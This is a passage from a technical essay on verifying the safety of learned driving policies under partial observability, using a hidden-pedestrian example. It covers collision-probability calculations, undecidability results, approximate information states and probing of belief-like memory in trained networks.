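For example, "pedestrian, clear" after the third tick is $0.4 \times 0.0208 + 0.08 \times 0.0792 = 0.0147$. This collision probability exceeds the limit of 0.01. For the latch, the second term disappears and the values in the same column are 0.1, 0.04, 0.016 and 0.0064. The rule that uses only the last tick gives $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$.

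Passing the limit has a price in needless stops, in which the car stops although nobody is behind the van.

| Controller | Collision probability | Limit of 0.01 | Probability of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| last tick only ($q = 1$) | 0.0400 | fails | 0.045 |
| leaky latch ($q = 0.2$) | 0.0147 | fails | 0.105 |
| latch ($q = 0$) | 0.0064 | passes | 0.128 |

For any leak $q$, the collision probability is $0.0064 + 0.0432\,q - 0.0096\,q^2$, which reaches 0.01 when $q$ is about 0.085. A policy of this form therefore keeps the collision probability below 0.01 if it loses an old glimpse in fewer than about one in twelve blank ticks.

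None of the controllers computes a belief, and the latch's memory would be a very poor one. Its node "alert" covers histories ranging from one glimpse and two blanks, where the correct belief in a pedestrian is 0.19, to three glimpses, where it is 0.995. The latch still makes the same final decision as a belief tracker with the earlier threshold of 0.05, because only three blanks bring the belief below that threshold. The verifier doesn't compute a belief based on the car's readings either, because the probabilities in the tick-by-tick table are averages over all possible readings. Sinha and Mahajan compare such a distribution to the belief of a designer who observes nothing.

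These results still assume independent misses. If the detector's first result always persisted, all three controllers would have the same collision probability, 0.04.

### Checking a given controller

With a fixed number of ticks, checking a finite-state controller only requires repeated multiplication, as at the van. Without a limit on the number of ticks, it requires solving linear equations. Let $x(s, m)$ be the probability that a run starting from road state $s$ and memory $m$ ever reaches a collision. It is 1 in a collision state and 0 in any state from which no collision is reachable. For every other state,

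$$x(s, m) = \sum_{s', m'} P(s', m' \mid s, m)\, x(s', m').$$

Suppose that a car with the leaky latch doesn't end the crossing when it is still at "alert" after the third reading. Instead it waits, keeps taking readings, and drives on as soon as its memory returns to "clear". At each tick of waiting, the pedestrian walks away for good with probability 0.1. If the pedestrian stays, the memory returns to "clear" with probability 0.08, and the car drives into a collision. Let $x$ be the probability of an eventual collision, given that the car is waiting and the pedestrian is there. Then

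$$x = 0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.9 \times 0.92\, x,$$

so $x = 0.42$. The total collision probability rises from 0.0147 to $0.0147 + 0.0853 \times 0.42 = 0.050$. The longer horizon makes the controller much less safe, but a single equation is enough to show it.

Solving larger systems of this kind is routine. Fixing a finite-state controller leaves a Markov chain with no free choices and no partial observability (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021, *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can verify temporal logic properties on these chains, and the methods scale to billions of states.

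But a short description of a road can imply a very large number of states. Thirty parked vans, each of which may or may not hide a pedestrian, give about a billion road states before the model includes any positions or speeds. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, 1997) studies models with such compact descriptions. It shows that many problems of testing or finding small plans are complete for complexity classes ranging from NP to PSPACE, meaning they are among the hardest in their class. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, and PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after a very long time. The linear equations are therefore easy to solve relative to the number of states, but not always relative to the length of the model's description.

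### Searching over all controllers

The question is much harder if it concerns all possible policies. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with an unbounded horizon, whether some policy succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Their result also holds when success means avoiding certain states, as a safe driving policy must.

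The proof builds on an older result about probabilistic automata. Such an automaton reads a string of letters and changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide for every automaton whether some string takes it to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. A POMDP in which every observation is the same is such an automaton, with actions as its letters, so an algorithm for all POMDPs would also solve the problem for automata. Intuitively, the problem is difficult because an optimal policy may need the full history, which has no maximum length (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*).

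The threshold question stays undecidable even for finite-memory controllers, because the result for automata already concerns finite strings, as Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) note in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*. They show that it is decidable whether some finite-memory controller satisfies a temporal property with probability 1. Their algorithm takes exponential time, which they prove is unavoidable in the worst case. The answer depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in the model's probabilities for those transitions don't affect it. Requiring probability 1 is too strict at the van, though, because any controller that ever drives past at speed has some chance of a collision.

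For safety, *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) shows that an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state to any chosen precision $\varepsilon$. The algorithm explores the beliefs that can arise and stops at any belief that gives a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ to a set of states from which some policy can avoid the bad state for ever. From every other belief, each policy has at least some fixed chance of reaching the bad state within a bounded number of steps, so a run can't continue indefinitely without reaching either the bad state or a belief where the algorithm stops. The exploration therefore needs only finitely many steps for any given precision. But the fixed chance in the proof can be extremely small, since with ten road states it contains a probability raised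 to the power 2,048. In general, no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal to any chosen precision.

The impossibility results concern whether a good policy exists, so they matter less to a verifier, who already has a policy and needs to check it. A developer's objection that safety under partial observability is undecidable therefore doesn't address the verifier's task. The results do mean that if the policy fails, no general procedure can establish whether a better one would meet the limit exactly.

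### Networks with real-valued memory

A recurrent network is a given policy, so the only remaining problem is to check it. But if its memory consists of real numbers, the product chain can have infinitely many states, and the linear-equation method no longer applies directly.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that networks with such a memory can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, and all the weights are rational numbers. They showed that 1,058 of these units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

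A recurrent network can store a stack of bits in one number $q$. Adding a 0 to the stack replaces $q$ with $q/4 + 1/4$, and adding a 1 replaces it with $q/4 + 3/4$. Starting from an empty stack, $q = 0$, adding a 1 gives $3/4$, and then adding a 0 gives $7/16$. To read the top bit, the network computes $4q - 2$ and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here $4q - 2 = -1/4$, which is clipped to 0, the correct bit. To remove this 0, the network computes $4q - 1 = 3/4$, which restores the earlier stack. Two such stacks and a finite control unit can simulate a Turing machine.

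Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether a particular unit ever takes the value 0. If that unit controlled the brakes, the question would be whether the car ever releases them. According to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), Hyötyniemi later obtained a similar encoding for recurrent networks of ReLU units. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four units wide are Turing complete when they run repeatedly on their own output, so using smaller networks doesn't avoid the difficulty.

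Unlike these constructions, the networks in cars use numbers with finite precision. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, calculate that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 zeros in the stack described above. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to find such carefully arranged weights. Siegelmann and Sontag note that their question becomes decidable for units that output only 0 or 1, since the network then has finitely many states.

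In principle, then, a network on a real computer is a finite-state controller, but this alone is of little practical use. A GRU with 512 memory components of 32 bits each, the size in the rebuilt openpilot network, has up to $2^{16384}$ memory values, or about $10^{4932}$, which is too many for anyone to write down the linear equations for the chain.

In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied how finite precision affects the analysis of state-space models, which are recurrent networks whose memory update is linear in the old memory. They asked whether any input sequence can lead the model to a specified output. This is undecidable with unlimited precision, and remains so if the number of bits grows even logarithmically with the length of the input. With a fixed number of bits, it is decidable, because if any sequence produces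 the output, then one of at most exponential length does, and an algorithm needs to search only up to that length. For the common type of model in which the input controls how much of each memory component persists, the fixed-precision problem is PSPACE-complete.

The type of network matters too. Weiss and colleagues show that a GRU's memory components stay between −1 and 1, while an LSTM can use a component as a counter that keeps rising. They trained both on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM recognized such strings correctly up to $n = 256$, before small counting errors built up. The GRU already accepted strings with one b too many at $n = 39$. A driving policy built on an LSTM might learn to count the ticks since the last glimpse, and on a long drive that count could reach values that no test drive produced. A GRU's memory has a range known in advance,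 but a count it learned may be unreliable even within the range of its training.

Limiting the horizon helps more than limiting the precision. For a fixed number of ticks, a verifier can unroll the recurrent network into an ordinary one that contains one copy of the memory update per tick. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* credits Katz and colleagues with proving that, for a ReLU network without recurrence, deciding whether some input in one region leads to an output in another is NP-complete. Alsmann and Lange also prove NP-completeness for state-space models on inputs of bounded length, if difficulty is measured against the number of ticks rather than the number of digits needed to write it. With two possible readings per tick, a glimpse or a blank, there are eight sequences over three ticks but $2^{200}$ over ten seconds at 20 ticks per second.

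These results concern whether a bad sequence exists, and at the van one always does. Proving a claim such as "at most 0.01 per crossing" is harder because it means calculating the total probability of the bad sequences. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this problem to counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas showing that a bad sequence exists takes only one solution. A method that finds one bad sequence quickly may therefore be no help in calculating how often the car will encounter one.

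A verifier who can't solve the full product chain has four main options. The first is to make the memory finite by extracting a finite-state controller from the network and model-checking it. The result then applies to the extracted controller, so the car must either run that controller or use a network shown to behave the same way. The second is to bound the memory with sets that contain every value it could take. This keeps the original network, but the sets may include so many impossible values that the proof fails. If neither works, a shield can restrict the car's actions, so that the safety argument depends on the shield's model of the road instead of the network's memory. The fourth option is sampling, which means running the car and its policy many times and counting the collisions. This works for any kind of memory, but it gives a statistical estimate, and the number of runs needed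 grows as the permitted collision probability shrinks.

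## Testing whether network memory works as a belief

These four options work whatever the network's memory contains. If a verifier could also show that the memory works as a belief, theorems about beliefs would apply to it, and an engineer could read from it what probability of a hidden pedestrian the car is acting on. For this, the memory only has to be an information state, which has an exact definition. It doesn't have to be a list of probabilities.

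### The two conditions

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define an information state by two conditions, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the memory's own next value. Let $m_t$ be the memory that results from history $h_t$, and $R_t$ the reward at tick $t$. For every history, every action $a$ and every set $B$ of memory values:

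$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid m_t, a],$$

$$P(m_{t+1} \in B \mid h_t, a) = P(m_{t+1} \in B \mid m_t, a).$$

If both conditions hold, a planner can work with the memory instead of the history and lose nothing.

The second condition is hard to check directly, but Subramanian and colleagues show that it follows from two simpler ones. The new memory must depend only on the old memory, the action and the new observation, and the memory must predict the next observation as well as the history does. A recurrent network meets the first by construction. That leaves testing whether, given the memory, the rest of the history still helps predict the next observation or reward. If it helps predict the reward, the memory is not an information state, but if it helps predict only the observation, the memory may still be one, because a car can drive well without predicting irrelevant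 details such as what the next billboard will show.

A policy can also be safe without an information state. Given the tick number, the current value of the latch at the van predicts its next value as well as the history does. But the latch fails the reward condition, because the expected loss from driving on varies by a factor of five between histories stored as "alert". The policy still meets the limit of 0.01 because the car stops after all of these histories.

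### Approximate information states and the value-loss bound

No trained network will satisfy the two conditions exactly. The approximate version allows an error in each. It needs a reward model $\hat r(m, a)$ and a model $\hat P(\cdot \mid m, a)$ of the next memory value, neither of which comes with a driving policy, so the verifier has to fit them. The memory is then an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximate information state if, for every history and every action,

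$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a] - \hat r(m_t, a)\bigr| \le \varepsilon, \qquad d_{\mathcal F}\bigl(P(m_{t+1} \in \cdot \mid h_t, a),\ \hat P(\cdot \mid m_t, a)\bigr) \le \delta.$$

Here $d_{\mathcal F}$ is a distance between probability distributions. It depends on a chosen class $\mathcal F$ of test functions and equals the largest difference in average that any of them shows:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \Bigl| \int f\, d\mu - \int f\, d\nu \Bigr|.$$

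If $\mathcal F$ contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, this is twice the usual total variation distance. The theorem also uses a scale factor $\rho_{\mathcal F}(f)$, the smallest positive number $r$ for which $f/r$ is in $\mathcal F$. For total variation, Subramanian and colleagues instead use half the gap between the largest and smallest values of $f$, which is enough for the distance bound to hold.

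The planner now solves the approximate problem

$$\hat V^*(m) = \max_a \Bigl[\hat r(m, a) + \gamma \int \hat V^*(m')\, \hat P(dm' \mid m, a)\Bigr]$$

and obtains a policy $\pi$ that always takes a maximizing action. For bounded rewards, the value $V^{\pi}_t$ that this policy achieves and the best achievable value $V_t$ satisfy, at every tick and for every history,

$$\bigl|V_t(h_t) - V^{\pi}_t(h_t)\bigr| \le 2\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\, \rho_{\mathcal F}(\hat V^*)\, \delta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

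Each tick adds at most $\varepsilon$ for the reward and $\gamma \rho_{\mathcal F}(\hat V^*) \delta$ for the next memory value, and dividing by $1 - \gamma$ sums these over all later ticks. The factor of 2 appears because both values can differ from $\hat V^*$ by up to $\alpha$.

For rare collisions this gets loose very quickly. Leaving the cost of delay out of account, suppose a collision has a reward of −1 and ends the run, and every other reward is 0. Values then lie between −1 and 0, and $\rho_{\mathcal F}(\hat V^*)$ is about 0.5 if some memory values mean that a collision is imminent. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$. These are very small errors: with this $\delta$, no event's predicted probability is off by more than 0.0005. But

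$$2\alpha = 2 \times \frac{0.0001 + 0.99 \times 0.5 \times 0.001}{0.01} = 0.119,$$

so the policy's discounted collision probability could be 0.119 above the optimum, almost twelve times the limit of 0.01 in the safety claim. Even with a perfect reward model, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the bound down to 0.01, and about $10^{-9}$ to bring it down to $10^{-7}$. If the verifier knows nothing about $\hat V^*$ beyond the range of the rewards, the total-variation form of the bound gives 9.92 for the same errors, which is useless for a probability.

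The loss bound is large mainly because the horizon is long. At 20 ticks per second, a discount factor of 0.99 spreads the weight over roughly five seconds of driving. Subramanian and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed number of ticks without discounting, in which the errors add up. Over three ticks, the errors above give $\alpha = 3 \times 0.0001 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0013$ and a loss of at most 0.0026, which would be a useful bound for a single crossing.

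### What the bound requires and which policy it covers

Both errors are worst cases over all histories and actions, including actions the policy never takes, so sampling can't establish them. Subramanian and colleagues suggest learning the summary by minimizing a weighted average of the squared errors. This is sensible for training, but the average can be low even if the error on a rare history is huge. If a team checks 10,000 independently sampled histories and finds no error above its chosen $\delta$, it can be 95% confident that histories with larger errors make up less than about 0.03% of the sampled distribution. The check doesn't show how large those errors could be, and the histories where they occur may well include a rare glimpse behind a van.

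The value-loss bound also concerns a policy computed from the summary by solving the approximate problem. A driving network learns its action rule in training, and that rule is not guaranteed to solve this problem, so the network could still drive into the pedestrian even if its memory were a perfect information state.

A companion theorem by Subramanian and colleagues partly closes this gap. For any policy that acts on the summary, regardless of how the policy was obtained, it bounds the difference between the policy's true value and its value in the approximate model. The bound has the same form as $\alpha$, but with the policy's own value function in place of $\hat V^*$ and without the factor of 2. If the verifier calculates a collision probability of 0.0064 for a trained policy in the approximate model, then with the errors from the three-tick example, the policy's true collision probability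 is at most 0.0077. Here, "true" means according to the stated model of the road.

This is a safety guarantee for a trained network, but it requires error bounds that hold for every history. To prove those bounds, the verifier needs the road model and an analysis of every memory value the network can reach. A verifier with both can often compute the collision probability from the product chain instead. I think the theorem is therefore most promising where that chain is too large to solve but a general argument bounds the errors. No such argument is available for a network trained in the ordinary way.

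### Measuring beliefs inside trained agents

Experiments can still show whether training tends to produce belief-like memory. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this in tasks with known models, so they could compute the belief and compare it with the memory. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the best achievable discounted reward for each history and action, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. They compared five kinds of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit and two bistable cells built for long-lasting memory. Each result is an average over four training runs.

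In the T-Maze, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember it. Lambrechts and colleagues used corridors of 50 and 100 steps, and a version in which the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time. In the Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a hilly map and observes only a noisy altitude. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing at the start. They computed the belief exactly in the mazes and approximated it with a particle filter in the Mountain Hike.

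The measure was mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated it with a further neural network, which computes a lower bound. In the 50-step maze the best agents reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and in the 100-step maze about 7.0 of 7.66. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return in either maze. Across all cells and stages of training, agents with more information about the belief tended to earn more:

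| Task | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Some of this correlation is inevitable, since both quantities rise during training. The total number of bits is also a poor guide to whether the agent has remembered the one thing that matters. The 50-step maze has 51 positions and two layouts. A memory that recorded the position perfectly but did not record the sign would score $\log_2 51 = 5.67$ bits, above the 5-bit mark, and the agent would still turn the wrong way half the time. The problem is worse on the road, where a hazard present in one drive in a thousand contributes only about 0.011 bits even if the readings reveal it completely, so its loss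 would hardly show in a total of several bits.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four variables that wandered at random and had no effect on reward, together with noisy observations of them. During training, information about the relevant part of the belief generally rose, while information about the irrelevant variables fell. The exception was one of the bistable cells in the maze, which performed badly and showed neither trend. With four irrelevant variables, the GRU in the maze still held more information about them than about the relevant part, because there was more information about them to hold. For a driving policy, "relevant" means relevant to the reward or other signal used in training. If a hidden pedestrian rarely affected that signal, this result gives no reason to expect the memory to track one.

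They also tested the GRU on histories produced with more random actions than its own policy would take. Information about the belief still increased during training, even with fully random actions, but they found less of this information as they added more noise. This is mildly encouraging for robustness, but random actions in a maze are a small change compared with a new city or a new camera.

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a policy may need even less than the relevant part of the belief. In their account, the memory has to carry only the value gradient, which measures how the best achievable cost changes when the true state changes slightly. The theory is exact for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. They tested it on a small nonlinear control task with six cell types. They used linear probes, which predict a quantity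 as a weighted sum of the memory's components, and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance they explain. After training on reward alone, the score for the true state was 0.81 for the LSTM, 0.93 for the GRU and about 0.95 to 0.96 for the rest. Only one cell, the state-space model S6, held clearly more about the value gradient than a linear readout of the true state would provide. The theory is therefore a better description of what a memory could usefully hold than of what ordinary training puts there, but it does give a reason not to treat a missing piece of belief as a defect in itself.

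A probe's results also depend on the coordinates it decodes. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that linear decoders could recover a foraging agent's position relative to the arena's origin, up to 50–100 steps into the past and future, but decoded egocentric distance no better than chance. A team that cannot decode a pedestrian's distance from the bumper should also try the pedestrian's position relative to the kerb.

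All these tests check whether one can recover the belief from the memory. A stricter test, called state machine simulation, also checks whether one can recover the memory from the belief. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues applied it in 2020 to meta-trained agents, which train on many related tasks so that they can adapt to a new one from experience. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues explain the method in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025). One learned function maps memory values to beliefs, and another maps beliefs to memory values. The two systems count as equivalent only if, in both directions, the mapped states match and lead to equally good decisions.

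Accounts of the 2020 result differ in emphasis. Lambrechts and colleagues say the agents' memory and the optimal statistic can be mapped into each other with low dissimilarity. Kuo and colleagues say the agents acted almost optimally in bandit problems (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs), but that their memory was not equivalent to the minimal belief, probably because the mapping was not one-to-one. In the van example, "glimpse, blank" and "blank, glimpse" give the same belief, 0.36. A network may store the two sequences as different values, in which case it is not guaranteed to act the same way on both.

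Kuo and colleagues extended the comparison to six kinds of task, including ones where the hidden state changes. Agents that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards came closer to the exact belief than agents trained on reward alone, even when both had found optimal policies. In hard tasks that required seeking information, only the predictive agents learned optimal policies. Adding a prediction objective is therefore sensible for a developer who wants a memory that others can check, though the memory still needs to be checked.

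### Belief geometry in sequence models

Since 2024 researchers have found similar structure in transformers, mostly in networks trained to predict sequences rather than control anything. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from processes with a few hidden states. They computed the exact belief for every input, then fitted a linear map from the network's activations (its internal values) to that belief. For a three-state process, the exact beliefs form a fractal pattern, and the same pattern appeared in the mapped activations.

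The controls Shai and colleagues used are worth copying. The map still worked on the 80% of the data they held out, and when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point. In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. There, distances between beliefs explained the layout of the activations better ($R^2$ = 0.95) than distances between next-symbol predictions did ($R^2$ = 0.31). But the last layer did not contain the belief, and they recovered it only by combining all layers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) cites further studies from 2025 that found belief geometry in networks trained on next-token prediction.

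A belief that a probe can find may still have no effect on what the network does. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested for this effect by changing activations and watching the output. They gave the language model Qwen-3-1.7B sequences from hidden processes and could steer its predictions by changing the part of the activations that carried the belief. In the first few layers, however, the probe already scored well on slowly changing, noisy processes, but changing the activations did nothing. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe scored well but every intervention failed. Dai and colleagues conclude that such models approximate the belief from a finite window of recent symbols instead of updating it step by step.

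The timing of the measurement also matters. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe recovered an agent's exact position in a grid world 34.8% of the time before the agent wrote out its reasoning, but only 13.1% afterwards (chance was 2.56%). A test of a driving model that reasons in text before it plans a path should therefore read the memory when the model computes the action.

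None of these experiments examined a driving policy. They show that networks trained on small problems with known models often develop belief-like memory, so it is only a reasonable hypothesis that a driving policy would too.

### A test for a driving policy

A team can test the hypothesis in simulation, where the road state is available. It picks the part of the belief that the safety claim depends on, such as the probability of a pedestrian behind the van, and computes it from the simulator's $T$ and $O$, exactly or with a particle filter. If misses persist in the training data but this reference belief is computed as if they were independent, a network that has correctly learned the persistence will score badly. Running the test with both versions of the observation model, one with independent misses and one with persistent misses, shows which one the memory fits better.

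Next, the team records the complete memory at each tick and fits a simple probe from it to the reference belief, preferably on the log-odds scale, so that the difference between 0.008 and 0.19 isn't negligible compared with larger ones. A linear probe is a good start, because a powerful one can calculate the belief itself from a memory that merely stores recent readings. The held-out data must be whole drives, since neighbouring ticks of one drive are nearly identical, and should include kinds of history that were rare in training, such as an early glimpse followed by a long run of blanks. To interpret the score, the team can compare it with those of a probe fitted to shuffled beliefs and a probe that receives only the latest observation.

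Even then, an overall score can be badly misleading. The next table compares four memories at the van after three readings. With each memory, the car drives on if the best estimate of the belief from that memory is below 0.05. The second memory discards a lone glimpse as noise, so it holds the same state after one glimpse as after none, but it gives exactly the right belief after two or three.

| Memory after three readings | Best possible $R^2$ for the belief | Collision probability |
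|---|---|---|
| exact belief | 1.00 | 0.0064 |
| discards a lone glimpse | 0.92 | 0.0352 |
| latch | 0.54 | 0.0064 |
| latest reading only | 0.48 | 0.0400 |

The memory that scores 0.92 violates the limit of 0.01 by a wide margin, while the latch, which scores 0.54, meets it. The score averages over all histories, but safety at the van depends on whether the memory distinguishes no glimpse from one glimpse. The team should therefore report errors separately for histories near the threshold and look most closely at pairs of histories that call for different actions but have similar memory values.

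The last step is to intervene. Dai and colleagues take pairs of histories with different beliefs, run the network on one and insert information from the other. They use three versions: replacing all the activations at one point, replacing only the main directions in which activations vary, and making the smallest change that moves the probe's reading to the new value. For a recurrent policy the full replacement proves nothing, because the action depends only on the memory, and swapping all of it must produce the other history's action. The narrower changes are the informative ones. If a linear probe reads $\hat y = w \cdot m + c$ and the target reading is $y$, the smallest change to the memory is

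$$\Delta m = \frac{y - \hat y}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Suppose the car has seen three blanks and is about to drive on. The team shifts the memory until the probe reads 0.19, the belief after a glimpse and two blanks. If the policy uses this estimate, the car should slow down. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect. If the random change has just as much effect, the original shift may have worked only by pushing the memory to values that never occur in driving, where the network's behaviour means little.

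If the probe does well on held-out drives and the action follows the intervention, the team has good evidence that the policy carries an estimate of the hidden pedestrian and acts on it, at least in drives like those tested. This justifies using the probe for diagnosis or for choosing which situations to test on the road. It doesn't justify replacing the network with a belief tracker in a safety proof, because the bounds require worst-case errors and the test measures average errors. A bad score doesn't prove that the policy is dangerous either, as the latch example shows. The most useful output may be the list of history pairs on which the probe or the intervention failed, since the team can run each one as a scenario with the whole car in the loop.

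## How learned memory departs from exact belief tracking

When the probe or the intervention fails on a pair of histories, the team needs to know why, because a network that forgets too fast needs a different repair from one that copies its own past actions. Exact belief tracking is a useful standard for finding the cause because it has definite rules for how evidence enters the belief and how it fades. Ordinary training can produce networks that break each of these rules.

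### Forgetting evidence too soon

An exact belief loses old evidence only as fast as the transition probabilities let the road change. In the van example, nothing changes during the three ticks, so a glimpse keeps its full weight, and the belief after a glimpse and two blanks is 0.19. In a recurrent network, evidence fades at whatever rate reduced the training error.

Suppose the one-unit network that stores the log odds now shrinks its accumulated evidence $e$ by a factor $\lambda$ at each tick before adding the new reading:

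$$e_t = \lambda\, e_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad \text{log odds} = -2.197 + e_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 2.485 for a glimpse and −0.865 for a blank. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the exact belief. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the network's estimate after a glimpse and two blanks is 0.047, just under the threshold of 0.05, so the car drives on. The decision changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.45. Real frame rates are much less forgiving. At 20 ticks per second, evidence keeps half its weight for two seconds only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.983, and with $\lambda = 0.9$ only 1.5% of it is left.

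Robot policies can also ignore the past when it is still in their input. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that policies that generate actions by removing noise step by step often miss the links between past and future actions. Training them to predict their past actions as well tripled the performance of policies with long histories, across six simulated and four real tasks. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), however, policies trained this way did not always improve with a longer history, and part of the gain came instead from freezing an image encoder trained on short histories. All these policies read a window of past inputs, so their failures come from neglecting the past rather than from fading gates, but the car at the van would make the same mistake.

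A simple test finds both faults. The team feeds the network two histories, one starting with a glimpse and the other with a blank, followed by the same run of blanks. Under the exact belief, the odds of a pedestrian stay 28.5 times as high in the first history as in the second, however long the run. In the leaky network, the logarithm of that ratio shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ at every tick. The team plots the probe's reading and the commanded speed against the number of blanks. After a glimpse and four blanks, the exact belief is 0.04 and an exact tracker would drive on too, so it is a fault only if the two speeds become equal earlier.

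### Recovering from a wrong start

Every tracker needs a starting belief, which may be wrong. Suppose the true starting probability of a pedestrian is 0.1 but the tracker starts at 0.01. After a glimpse and two blanks, its belief is 0.021 instead of 0.19, and the car drives on. Further readings never correct the odds, which stay wrong by a factor of 11, but they push both beliefs towards the truth, so the difference between the two probabilities disappears. Theorists call a filter (a procedure that updates an estimate with each new observation) stable if it recovers from a wrong start in this way.

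Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that informative observations are enough for this, however the road state changes. Their condition is that different beliefs must predict clearly different readings. If $O^\top b$ is the distribution of readings that belief $b$ predicts, then for some $\gamma > 0$ and all beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

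$$\lVert O^\top b - O^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1 .$$

Now let one filter start from the correct belief and another from equal probabilities for all $|S|$ road states. Averaged over drives, the distance between them after $t$ ticks obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\, \lVert b_t - b'_t \rVert_1 \le (1 - \gamma^4)^t\, |S| .$$

At the van, $\gamma$ is $0.6 - 0.05 = 0.55$, so the bound shrinks by about 9% per tick. After three ticks it is 1.5, which is a weak constraint because two distributions are never more than 2 apart. It takes 32 ticks to fall below 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery after a second or two of continuous observation, but not during a crossing that lasts only three readings.

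It gives no guarantee if an obstruction persists. The road state must then include whether the view is blocked, and a permanently hidden pedestrian produces the same blanks as an empty pavement, so $\gamma$ is 0. If the detector's first result always persists, a filter that started at 0.01 drops to 0.004 after the first blank and stays there for ever, while the correct belief is 0.045. Golowich and colleagues also note that their condition requires at least as many possible observations as states. A detector that reports only "glimpse" or "blank" can't satisfy it if there are more than two road states.

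Filters can also recover because the road itself changes so quickly that the past stops mattering. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review results of this kind. One uses the Dobrushin coefficient $\delta$, which measures how much the possible outcomes from two different states overlap, taking the pair with the least overlap. It is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Under any policy, the expected distance between two filters shrinks each tick by at least the factor

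$$\alpha = (1 - \delta(T))\,(2 - \delta(O)),$$

provided that $\alpha$ is below 1. At the van the road state never changes, so $\delta(T) = 0$. The readings overlap by $0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45$, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 1.55, and the result doesn't apply. It would need $\delta(T)$ above 0.35, meaning that more than a third of what is behind the van is effectively redrawn at random every tick. Another result in the review covers every sequence of readings instead of the average, but it requires the same next road states to be possible from every present one. That rules out ordinary traffic, since a car can't jump 50 metres in a tick.

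Filter stability is also the best theoretical argument for windows. If a filter soon forgets its starting belief, the recent readings alone nearly determine the current belief, as *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) explains for policies that use only recent history. But the bounds are loose. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a collision penalty of 1, Kara and Yüksel's bound requires a window of 69 ticks to guarantee that using a window loses at most 0.01, even when the policy is optimal for that window.

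None of these theorems covers a trained network, because the network doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It has a comparable guarantee if its memory update is contractive, which means that for the same action and reading, two different memories always move closer together:

$$\lVert u(m, a, o) - u(\tilde m, a, o) \rVert \le \kappa\, \lVert m - \tilde m \rVert, \qquad \kappa < 1 .$$

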